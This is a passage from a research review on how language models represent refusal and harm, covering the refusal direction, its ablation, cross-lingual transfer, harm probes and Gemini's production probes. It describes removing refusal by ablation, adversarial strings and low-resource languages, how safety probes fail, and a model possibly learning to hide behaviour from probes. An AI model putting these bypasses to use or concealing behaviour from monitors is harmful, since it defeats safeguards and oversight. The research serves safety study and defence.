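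Some safety researchers object to the approach even if it works, because they want to keep interpretability tools out of training and use them afterwards to check a model for deception or other hidden problems. *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a LessWrong post, argues that optimising against a tool eventually degrades it. Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, argues that this is an empirical question that researchers should study. Nanda, who also worked on the studies by Obeso and by Wong, is more worried about methods that retrain the probe repeatedly during training, because these could push a model towards representations that no probe can read. With a frozen probe, researchers may be able to train a new one afterwards. One reply to the post points out that if bad behaviour disappears after training on internal signals,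 the model may have learned to hide it, and that developers may adopt a useful method without checking.

Goodfire's evidence on this point is encouraging but narrow. The reward probes selected successful corrections and retractions about as often when run on the trained model's activations as when run on the original's. The researchers checked only one training run and only the probes that score corrections, so the result doesn't show whether a probe for something else, such as deception, would still work on the trained model.

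## The refusal direction

Researchers have controlled refusal much more successfully than hallucination. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. In each model, removing a single direction made the model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. This is the strongest early case of researchers finding a component behind a behaviour and using it to control that behaviour. Later work has narrowed what can be concluded from this result about how refusal works.

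### One direction in 13 models

The refusal direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. The researchers computed many such differences and picked the one that affected refusal most and other behaviour least.

The researchers tested removing the refusal direction on 100 harmful requests. They searched the replies for stock refusal phrases and had a second model judge whether the content was harmful. They also tested adding the direction on 100 harmless requests. When they added it in Gemma 7B and asked for three health benefits of yoga, the model declined, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

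Removal did little damage to other abilities. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, for the largest model in each family.

| Model | MMLU (general knowledge) | ARC (school science) | GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
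| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Only TruthfulQA scores fell consistently. The benchmark's questions cover conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which a model might normally decline to discuss, so the researchers were not surprised to see some change.

Evidence also suggests that models use this direction without any intervention. Adding certain strings of odd text to a harmful request makes a model comply. In Qwen 1.8B, one such string reduced the activations' alignment with the refusal direction to about the level seen for harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction normally attended to the harmful request, but attended to the string when it was present. This analysis covers only one model and one string. Che and Li's swaps of natural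 values in Gemma 2 2B also support this conclusion.

Removing the direction did not remove every refusal. Without it, Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 63% of test requests, but to only 4% when its standard safety instructions came before the request. Qwen 72B's standard instructions are minimal, and including them made almost no difference. Llama 2 therefore seems to have another way to refuse, which written instructions can activate.

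Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an "existence proof" and say that the direction's meaning is unclear. Because the direction comes from comparing harmful with harmless requests, it could represent harm or danger as easily as refusal.

### Many directions with the same effect

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched seven models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters for other directions that control refusal. They started from random directions and optimised each one until it had the intended effects on refusal and little effect on harmless requests. Removing one of these directions reduced TruthfulQA scores by about 40% less, on average, than removing the difference in means, which is computed by averaging activations. Part of the drop seen with the difference in means therefore came from the choice of direction rather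 than the loss of refusal.

The researchers then looked for whole regions of such directions. A cone contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero

where the b's are directions at right angles to one another. They found cones of up to five dimensions in which the directions generally controlled refusal. To test each cone, they drew 256 directions from it at random. The weakest of these became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and in Gemma 2 2B performance fell markedly beyond four dimensions. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, the larger ones supported more dimensions.

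Two directions at right angles can still affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one, the other became weaker in later layers because the layers in between are not linear. They therefore set a stricter test, in which removing either direction must leave the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions trained to meet this test still affected refusal more than random directions did, although the effect declined with each new one. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had a larger effect than removing one. They conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal.

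A single mechanism could produce a similar pattern. Suppose that a model refuses whenever w·x is high enough, where w = (1, 0), and that a harmful request gives x = (10, 0). Take two directions at right angles, d₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and d₂ = (0.71, −0.71):

| Intervention | w·x | d₂·x |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7.1 |
| Add 5 units of d₁ | 13.5 | 7.1 |
| Add 5 units of d₂ | 13.5 | 12.1 |
| Remove d₁ | 5 | 7.1 |
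| Remove d₁ and d₂ | 0 | 0 |

This invented model has only one mechanism, which responds to w, yet either d₁ or d₂ can push the model towards refusal. Removing d₁ does not change the projection on d₂, and removing both has more effect than removing one. The experiments on real models show that many directions have the same effect, but they are weaker evidence that there are many mechanisms.

Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that training every new direction to reproduce the same replies may also have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They generated those replies using the original difference in means.

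### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for reasons other than danger, such as lacking a necessary ability (seeing an image, for example) or needing information the user left out. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters.

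The cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. Directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled those for missing abilities or unclear requests. A cosine of 0.5 is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because ten of the eleven directions were computed by subtracting the same average over benign prompts. If two such directions are equally long, a cosine of 0.5 means the two kinds of request are as far from each other as each is from the benign ones.

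The directions nevertheless had nearly the same effect when the researchers added them. The test set contained 100 requests that a model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unmodified model was wrong on half of each group. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model refused after steering.

| Direction computed from | Gemma 2 9B, should refuse | Gemma 2 9B, should answer | Llama 3 8B, should refuse | Llama 3 8B, should answer |
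|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mixed safety requests | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 100 | 97 | 88 | 85 |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 98 | 97 | 92 | 90 |
| Incomplete requests | 92 | 94 | 65 | 70 |

Steering made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. It did not help them tell which requests to refuse, and overall accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 53.5% for every direction in all three models. Most refusal and over-refusal rates at these steering strengths are close to 100%, which would hide differences between directions. But Joad and colleagues also report that the two rates rose together at lower strengths.

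A better choice of direction can apparently improve this trade-off. On an over-refusal benchmark, the optimised directions that Wollschläger's team found made models refuse more harmful requests than the difference in means did, without making them refuse more harmless ones.

The 11 directions differed more in how the model refused. Directions from requests that treat the model as human led it to stress that it is not human, and directions from incomplete requests led it to briefly express confusion. Hate-speech directions and other directions from the same benchmark led it to give moral judgements or professional disclaimers.

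The directions also differed in how many refusals their removal eliminated. In Gemma, removing a direction computed from a single kind of refusal eliminated at most 14% of refusals in a pool that covered all kinds, while removing one computed from a mixture of all 11 eliminated 81%. The researchers take this as a sign of a common component. The direction computed from mixed safety requests is the closest to the one that Arditi's team found, yet removing it eliminated only 2% of Gemma's refusals. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's report elsewhere that removing the safety direction made refusals collapse on safety test sets.

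To find out why different directions have such similar effects, Joad and colleagues looked for SAE features that were active just before a refusal but not before an answer. A small core of features, including some for harmful requests and illegal content, appeared across the different kinds of refusal. A longer tail, including features for legal disclaimers and expressions of confusion, appeared in only one or a few. When the researchers averaged the directions of the top ten features for each kind of refusal and steered with the result, refusal and over-refusal again rose together. Steering with random features had much weaker effects. The feature labels are less certain, since a language model helped write them, and some shared features were labelled as being about harm on one dataset and about missing abilities on another.

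A model can also refuse because its instructions tell it to. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) compared such refusals with safety refusals in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. A single direction was enough to control safety refusals, and different ways of computing one gave distinct directions that worked about equally well. Removing those directions did little to stop a model from refusing when it had been told to refuse everything, which fits the earlier result with Llama 2's safety instructions.

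The researchers then built sets of up to five directions specifically for general refusal. Removing these sets had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's replies less coherent. They infer that general refusal has a more complex geometry, but they computed these directions from activations at the end of complete replies, whereas the safety directions came from activations on requests. A direction that separates finished refusals from finished answers may have little to do with the decision to refuse.

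### How Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches a refusal

Averages over many requests don't show the steps between reading a request and refusing it. In the study that examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku declines questions about unfamiliar names, Anthropic's researchers also used attribution graphs to trace these steps for harmful requests. When a user asked how to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activated features for bombs and weapons. Together with "make", these activated features for making a bomb, which fed into features for dangerous weapon requests. Those activated broader features for harmful requests and refusals, which raised the probability of "I", the usual first word of Haiku's refusals.

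The researchers also estimated how features influence one another regardless of the prompt. Working backwards from a general "harmful request" feature, they found features for particular harms, such as backdoors in computer systems. These particular features were mostly active in text like that used in pretraining, when a model learns to predict ordinary text, while the general ones were mostly active in conversations between a user and an assistant, which resemble fine-tuning data. Feature sets trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features.

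This led the researchers to propose that Haiku learned about many separate harms in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connected them to general features that trigger a refusal. They did not test this by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning. But Kissane and colleagues, whose 2024 work Joad's team cites, found that base models already refuse a substantial number of requests, so fine-tuning may partly strengthen existing connections.

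Across 200 varied harmful prompts, several dozen features repeatedly had a strong influence on Haiku's refusals and were strongly connected to one another. They fell loosely into several groups by meaning, which suggests that the refusal mechanism is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier.

The refusal mechanism depends on its inputs, as one failure shows. The researchers gave Haiku a word puzzle whose solution was "bomb" and asked for instructions for making one. Haiku produced the word piece by piece without combining the letters into the concept internally, and it began to comply. Its own text about making a bomb then activated the features for harmful requests, and it refused at the start of the next sentence. At that point, one group of refusal features made it more likely to open with "However", while another made it more likely to refuse directly with "I".

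### Whether the direction holds across languages

If a direction represents refusal in general, it should work in any language the model understands. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with harmful and harmless prompts in 14 languages. Removing a direction computed from English increased compliance in all 14. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well in the three models tested, usually bringing compliance close to 90% or higher. The directions for different languages were also roughly parallel.

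Yoruba was an exception because the models rarely refused harmful requests in it to begin with. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 2% in English. The researchers found that models often separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English, so a harmful request may not activate the refusal direction strongly enough to cause a refusal.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, three languages with little training text. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with.

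| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 25 | 88 | 92 |
| From English | 100 | 100 | 98 | 99 |
| From Belarusian | 93 | 96 | 90 | 97 |
| From Bashkir | 6 | 44 | 72 | 85 |
| From Tajik | 33 | 72 | 89 | 92 |

High figures in the last two columns can be misleading, because the model already complied with most of those requests. Ivanova therefore measured how much of the possible increase each intervention achieved:

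effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

The Bashkir direction had an effect of 0.01 on English requests. The Tajik direction had an effect of about 0.30 on English requests and 0.63 on Belarusian ones, but none on Tajik ones. Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably affect refusal in any language, which is too strong for Tajik.

This asymmetry is expected, given how researchers compute the direction. If a model rarely refuses in a language, harmful and harmless requests in that language may differ in many ways, but not much in whether they lead to a refusal. Adding the English direction still reduced compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model can therefore refuse in both languages, but harmful requests often don't trigger a refusal.

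Two other studies compare activations directly. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, examined Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For each language they computed the difference in means r between harmful and safe prompts. They then measured how much of the English difference it contained:

share retained = (r_English · r) / (r_English · r_English)

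The share was below 10%, and sometimes negative, in 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model with reported figures. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. These figures describe activations and do not include refusal rates.

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) covered 18 languages. In languages with a moderate amount of training text, such as Hindi and Turkish, probes could still separate harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.85, but the activations often did not lie far enough along the English refusal direction to produce a refusal. Later experiments in English have also studied this separation between information about harm and refusal.

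Models also differ in how closely their safety features align with their language features. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, compared SAE features for safety with those that identify the language of the prompt, using eight languages. The two pointed in similar directions in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, but remained largely separate in Gemma 2 9B. Where the directions were similar, changing the safety features could also change the language of the reply, in one case completely. A direction that transfers between languages in one model may therefore have different side effects in another model.

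### One handle for many parts

When Arditi's team wrote that a single direction "mediates" refusal, they meant that removing it prevents refusal and adding it causes refusal. Neither result requires refusal to come from one place. Because the residual stream is a sum, its projection on a direction d is one too:

d·x = d·x₀ + d·c₁ + d·c₂ + … + d·cₙ

Here x₀ is the token's starting vector and the c's are the outputs of attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Removing d cancels all these terms at once, however many components produced them, and adding a large multiple of d can outweigh them. Researchers can therefore control refusal without knowing which components normally cause it, and the dozens of features in Haiku are compatible with a single effective direction in other models.

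The direction clearly has a causal effect on refusal, but so do other directions. It is also of limited use for control, because adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests too. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a further complication in a multilingual model. Adding a direction for harm in a single pass through the network raised the probability of refusal words, but the effect disappeared by the final layers. The same direction did produce refusals when the researchers kept applying it while the model wrote its reply. So a single direction can be enough to steer a refusal that the model builds up over many tokens.

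A developer could use the direction to detect harmful requests, but the evidence from Bashkir, Tajik and the word puzzle suggests that this method would miss requests the model fails to refuse, which are the ones a developer most needs to catch.

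## How models represent harm separately from refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a signal that marks a request as harmful whether or not the model refuses it. The signal appears at the end of the user's request, slightly earlier in the prompt than the refusal direction.

### Two positions in the prompt

Before a chat model processes a message, software wraps it in a template, a fixed set of tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the model's reply begins. The model can first draw on the whole request at the request's last token, and it computes the first word of its reply at the template's last token. Arditi's team computed the refusal direction from template tokens.

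Zhao and colleagues studied chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They sorted requests into four groups, according to whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. At each position, they averaged the activations over the two groups in which the model had behaved as intended. This gave one average for refused harmful requests (μ₁) and one for answered harmless requests (μ₂). They could then compare any other request's activation x with both:

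s = cos(x, μ₁) − cos(x, μ₂)

A positive score means that the request looks more like a refused harmful one. The informative cases are the model's mistakes, because harm and refusal then point to different averages:

| Request | At the end of the request, resembles | At the end of the template, resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
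| Harmless, but the model refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

The activations therefore seem to group by harm at the first position and by refusal at the second. The researchers also checked neighbouring tokens, and only the last token of the request showed this grouping by harm in all three models.

Zhao and colleagues raise another possible reading of the right-hand column. The activations might still group by harm at the end of the template, but the model might have misjudged these particular requests. Distinguishing the two readings requires an intervention.

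### Steering one signal at a time

The harmfulness direction is the difference between the models' mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, measured at the end of the request. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone cannot distinguish the two.

Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which harm and refusal call for opposite answers. After each request, they asked whether it could cause harm, and the model had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that represents a request as harmful should therefore give the agreeable answer. The table shows their examples.

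| Request | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| How to make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The experiment shows that the two directions have different effects. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, because "No" is a word of refusal. In a discussion on LessWrong, Zhao and colleagues confirmed that the "refusal rate" they plot for this task is the share of "No" answers, and suggested that the refusal direction mostly produces refusal words. If so, steering with it could force a "No" regardless of whether the model represented the request as harmful. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would make a better test.

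In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was about 0.1. But a low cosine does not show that two directions represent different properties. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, computed harm directions in four small chat models in two ways, from activations across the whole prompt and from the last template token. These two directions were 73 degrees apart, a cosine of about 0.29. Each still separated harmful from harmless requests when applied to the activations used to compute the other, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99.

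Llorente-Saguer also provides better evidence that the harm signal does not depend on refusal. Harm detection stayed within 0.003 AUROC of the original models' score in public versions from which others had removed the refusal direction.

### Harmful compliance with the signal intact

If a model represents harm separately from refusal, it can register a request as harmful and still answer it. *SafeDepth* (2026) found that 62 of 200 harmful prompts had already registered as dangerous at layer 20 but still led to a harmful answer.

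Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, studied this on a much larger scale. Companies often fine-tune chat models on their own data, which can weaken refusals even if the data are harmless. A lower refusal rate could mean that the model no longer distinguishes harmful requests, or that it still does but no longer acts on the distinction. The researchers made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using ordinary data such as general instructions, programming tasks and school mathematics. In 84 of them, harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points.

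For each original model, they trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied the same probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. A newly trained probe might have found the information somewhere else, whereas a frozen one tests whether the original signal is still in place. They measured how far apart the two kinds of request were with

d′ = (mean score on harmful requests − mean score on harmless requests) / (pooled standard deviation of the scores)

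and divided d′ in the fine-tuned model by d′ in the original. A result of 1 means that fine-tuning left the separation unchanged.

| Position of the probe | Separation kept where refusal held up (median) | Separation kept where refusal weakened (median) | Harmful requests missed where refusal weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the request | 1.01 | 1.03 | At most 3% |
| End of the template | 0.87 | 0.38 | 39% (median) |

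The harm signal at the end of the request remained in every model, including a version of Ministral 8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, models whose compliance had risen more also lost more separation (a rank correlation of −0.87). Some of that loss is unrelated to safety, since a probe for the length of the request also kept only 0.58 to 0.72 of its separation there. However, the length probe's losses followed the change in refusal much less closely.

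A probe does not show what the model uses, so fine-tuning may have weakened a link between the harm signal and refusal, or refusal may have depended on something else all along. Cao and colleagues also took their harmful and harmless requests from different collections, which a probe might tell apart by style. When they repeated the test on requests matched for length and on requests from new sources, the contrast between the two positions remained, although the probes were weaker on the new sources even before fine-tuning.

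### Probes that learn the wording

Zhao and colleagues turned the score at the end of the request into a detector called Latent Guard. It needs only about 200 example requests to compute the two averages. On harmful requests that used persuasive wording to get an answer from Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify unsafe text.

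A high score on such a test can have a trivial cause. Llorente-Saguer noticed that the harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used collection, all end with a full stop, while most of the harmless instructions in Alpaca, another collection, do not. This difference alone was enough to separate the two collections almost perfectly until he removed the punctuation.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes for malicious requests generally work this way. They trained a simple classifier on the last layer's activations at the last token for each of seven chat models, which had 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was above 98% when the training and test requests came from the same collections. They then trained probes on Alpaca and one of two harmful collections, and tested them on other collections. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of the models.

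| Model | Harmful training set | Same collections | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 87.6 | 21.0 | 36.2 |
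| Qwen2.5 72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.8 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

The last two columns show the share of harmful requests that the probes detected. No probe for any of the seven models detected more than 43.4% of the harmful requests in an unseen collection. Using an earlier layer or a base model did not help much.

The researchers then ran several controls to find out what the probes had learned:

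- A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was 84 to 100% accurate when the training and test data came from the same collections. Success on that test therefore requires no understanding of harm.
- GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8 to 37% of these requests as harmless.
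- When GPT-4o also reworded the innocent requests, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100%.
- On harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process (that is, stop a computer program), the probes raised false alarms 40 to 80% of the time.

The second and fourth controls are strong evidence that these probes respond to sentence patterns and trigger words. The third is harder to interpret because a probe that tends to label any unfamiliar wording harmless will get reworded innocent requests right for the wrong reason. Harmful requests reworded in the same way would have been a useful comparison.

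A probe that had learned nothing relevant would not normally be wrong 99% of the time, so the near-zero scores also need explaining. BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions consist mostly of questions, whereas Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe trained on harmful questions and harmless instructions could learn to tell questions from instructions, and would then classify nearly everything in AdvBench as harmless. Wang and colleagues also report accuracy at a fixed threshold instead of AUROC, so harmful requests may still have received higher scores than harmless ones.

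Directions separate harmful from harmless requests much better when the training and test collections resemble one another. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions on AdvBench and Alpaca and tested them partly on three unseen collections. The average AUROC across 12 small models was 0.982, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless requests, the directions caught only about 80% of harmful ones. A safety classifier with 9 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.94 and caught 30% of harmful requests at the same false-positive rate.

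When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether a request was safe, the answers were right at least 96.5% of the time. The models could evidently distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in these collections, but the probes had not learned to detect that distinction in the models' activations.

### Does the harm signal add anything to the text?

A harm signal is useful as a safeguard if it detects harmful requests that the model would answer and that a text filter that uses little compute would miss. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested both conditions on 15 chat models, using reworded versions of harmful and harmless requests.

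They first checked whether each signal follows the model's own decisions, using requests that one model refuses and another answers. For two models A and B, they calculated the AUROC with which A's harm score predicts A's refusals on these requests, did the same for B, and computed

Π = AUROC for A + AUROC for B − 1

If each request got the same score from both models, the score would predict B's refusals as badly as it predicted A's well, and Π would be 0. A score that follows each model's own decisions gives a positive Π. For comparison, the probability that a model's first word is a refusal word gave a Π of about 0.45 to 0.49.

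The results support the distinction between the two positions. Scores at the end of the request were largely similar across models regardless of their decisions, while scores at the end of the template varied with each model's decision.

Neither position provided a good safeguard. In all 15 models, Latent Guard at the end of the request ranked harmful requests less accurately than a TF-IDF classifier, which weights words by how distinctive they are. Better probes at the same position only matched text classifiers trained on the same examples. At the end of the template, probes caught 44% of harmful requests, while the model's own refusals caught 32% at the same rate of false alarms. But this gain tracked the model's inclination to refuse, so such a signal cannot catch a request that the model is fully willing to answer. Part of the gain also came from hedged or unusually worded refusals that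 the researchers' phrase search had counted as answers.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* reports a more favourable result for a detector that follows the harm signal from layer to layer. In OLMo 2 7B, the detector averaged an F1 score of 89.3 out of 100 on eight benchmarks. F1 combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of flags that are correct. The detector beat earlier activation-based detectors by 2.3 to 4.1 points, but a comparison with detectors of the same type does not show that the activations contain more information than the text does.

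### Probes built for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempt to make probes reliable enough for a commercial product. The team worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash and studied one kind of harm, requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to tell from legitimate work by vocabulary alone, because people who defend computer systems use the same words.

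The training data reflected this difficulty. It included harmful requests, ordinary traffic, and harmless security questions chosen by experts, such as one about how a well-known data breach happened. It also included long conversations, some that stayed harmless and others that gradually became malicious. The researchers set the thresholds on separate data and tested on data that differed from both the training data and the data used to set the thresholds.

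The change of input that did most damage to earlier designs was length. A standard linear probe averages its score over all n tokens:

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Suppose a probe scores 100 tokens of a harmful request at 10 each and every other token at 0. The average score is 5 in a 200-token prompt, but about 0.001 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, roughly the length of the long test prompts. Using the highest token score instead of the average avoids this dilution, but then any harmless token that scores high enough can trigger a false alarm. One probe that used the highest score flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

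The design that the researchers selected is a compromise. It takes a weighted average over each run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest:

score = highest value, over all runs of ten tokens, of (α₁v₁ + … + α₁₀v₁₀) / (α₁ + … + α₁₀)

Here v is a token's learned harm score and α is the learned weight on that token. The table compares this "rolling" probe with other probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify the request. The attention probe uses similar weights but averages over the whole prompt. All figures are percentages.

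| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary requests | False alarms, harmless security questions | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Missed, short harmful requests | Missed, long harmful prompts | Missed, harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.1 | 11.4 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 10.1 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 7.0 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 |
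| Rolling probe | 0.7 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 14.1 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 |

Although it was trained without long prompts, the rolling probe missed only 3.0% of the harmful ones. Training on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times the resources. The rolling probe missed about a quarter of harmful conversations, even though its training data included some. All the classifiers, including the prompted language models, also missed some deliberately disguised requests.

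Running the probe takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to run a language model as a classifier, because Gemini has to compute the activations anyway. This makes it practical to check every request, but harmful requests are rare, so most of the requests it flags are harmless. If 100 of a million requests were harmful, a probe with error rates like those for short and ordinary requests would catch about 91 of them and flag about 7,000 harmless ones.

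Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two methods. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Passing on about 8% of requests gave a lower overall error than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since deployed probes informed by this work in public versions of Gemini.

### How far the Gemini results answer the criticism

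The failures that Wang and colleagues found came partly from training on collections that differed in form as well as in harm, which let probes rely on form. The harmless security questions in Google's data make that shortcut less useful, because a probe that flagged every mention of hacking would do badly on them. The rolling probe's false-alarm rate on such questions was 6.7%, compared with 40 to 80% in the earlier study. Better training data may not account for the whole gap, because the models and questions were different and Google's probes read every token rather than only the last.

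These results show that a probe can handle some changes of input if its designers anticipate them, but not that it will handle changes nobody planned for. The main tests also cover only one kind of harm. It remains unclear whether the probes detect more than wording, because Kramár and colleagues compared them with other probes and language models but not with a word-counting classifier trained on the same data. The missing comparison matters more to researchers who want to know whether the model represents harm than to a company that needs a cheap filter.

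## Safety neurons, attention heads and sparse features

Several teams have searched neurons, attention heads and SAE features for the components that normally produce a refusal, which the refusal direction does not identify. They have found small sets with large effects on how models handle harmful requests, but the sets depend on the method and the data, and changing these components often damages the model in other ways.

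### Neurons that change during safety training

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared models before and after safety training. They trained base versions of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on ordinary conversations, and then on pairs of replies to prefer the less harmful one. Both versions of each model then read the same prompts and replies, and each neuron received a score:

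change score = √(average over reply tokens of (activation after safety training − activation before)²)

The researchers called the 20,000 highest-scoring neurons in each model "safety neurons". These were 5.7% of all neurons in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma.

To test the safety neurons' effect, the researchers copied their activations from the safety-trained version of the model into the earlier one. A safe reply takes many tokens, so they repeated the copying for each token. Both versions processed the text so far, and the earlier version then generated the next token using the copied activations. A separate model scored how harmful the finished replies were. Copying activations from the same number of random neurons in the same layers had no effect.

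Chen and colleagues report that the safety neurons restore over 90% of the safety performance. A stricter measure is the share of the improvement they recover:

share recovered = (score before − score with copying) / (score before − score after safety training)

The table gives this share, calculated from the study's average scores on four sets of harmful requests.

| Model | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailbreakLLMs |
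|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 102% | 104% | 81% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 87% | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma 7B | 81% | 67% | 71% | 77% |

The effect is large everywhere, but it reaches 90% in only three of the twelve cases.

The training method also limits what we can conclude. Chen and colleagues trained only a multiplier for each feed-forward neuron and left the neurons' own weights unchanged. This made the two versions of the model easy to compare, but it also meant safety training could act only through neurons. Ordinary safety training can change any weight, including those of attention heads, and the researchers acknowledge that its effect on safety neurons is unknown.

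Within this design, five training runs with different random seeds produced sets of safety neurons that overlapped by more than 95%. The change score rates each neuron separately, so it doesn't choose arbitrarily between correlated neurons as a sparse probe does. It is less clear what the neurons represent. The top ones in Llama 2 promote tokens such as food words, conjunctions and closing brackets, none of which are obviously related to danger or refusal.

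### Safety and helpfulness in the same neurons

Developers often find that safety training makes a model less helpful, an effect known as the alignment tax. To look for its cause, Chen and colleagues trained further versions of the models to prefer more helpful replies and ranked the neurons again. The rankings for safety and helpfulness were highly correlated, while those for reasoning and for extracting information from text were much less similar to either.

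About 15,000 neurons ranked highly for both safety and helpfulness. When Chen and colleagues copied these neurons' activations from the helpful version of Llama 2 into the safe one, its helpfulness score rose by 9.3 and its harm score by 9.7. Copying in the opposite direction lowered the harm score by 12.9 and the helpfulness score by 3.5. Mistral and Gemma showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that the two goals require different activations from the same neurons, which would explain why improving one worsens the other.

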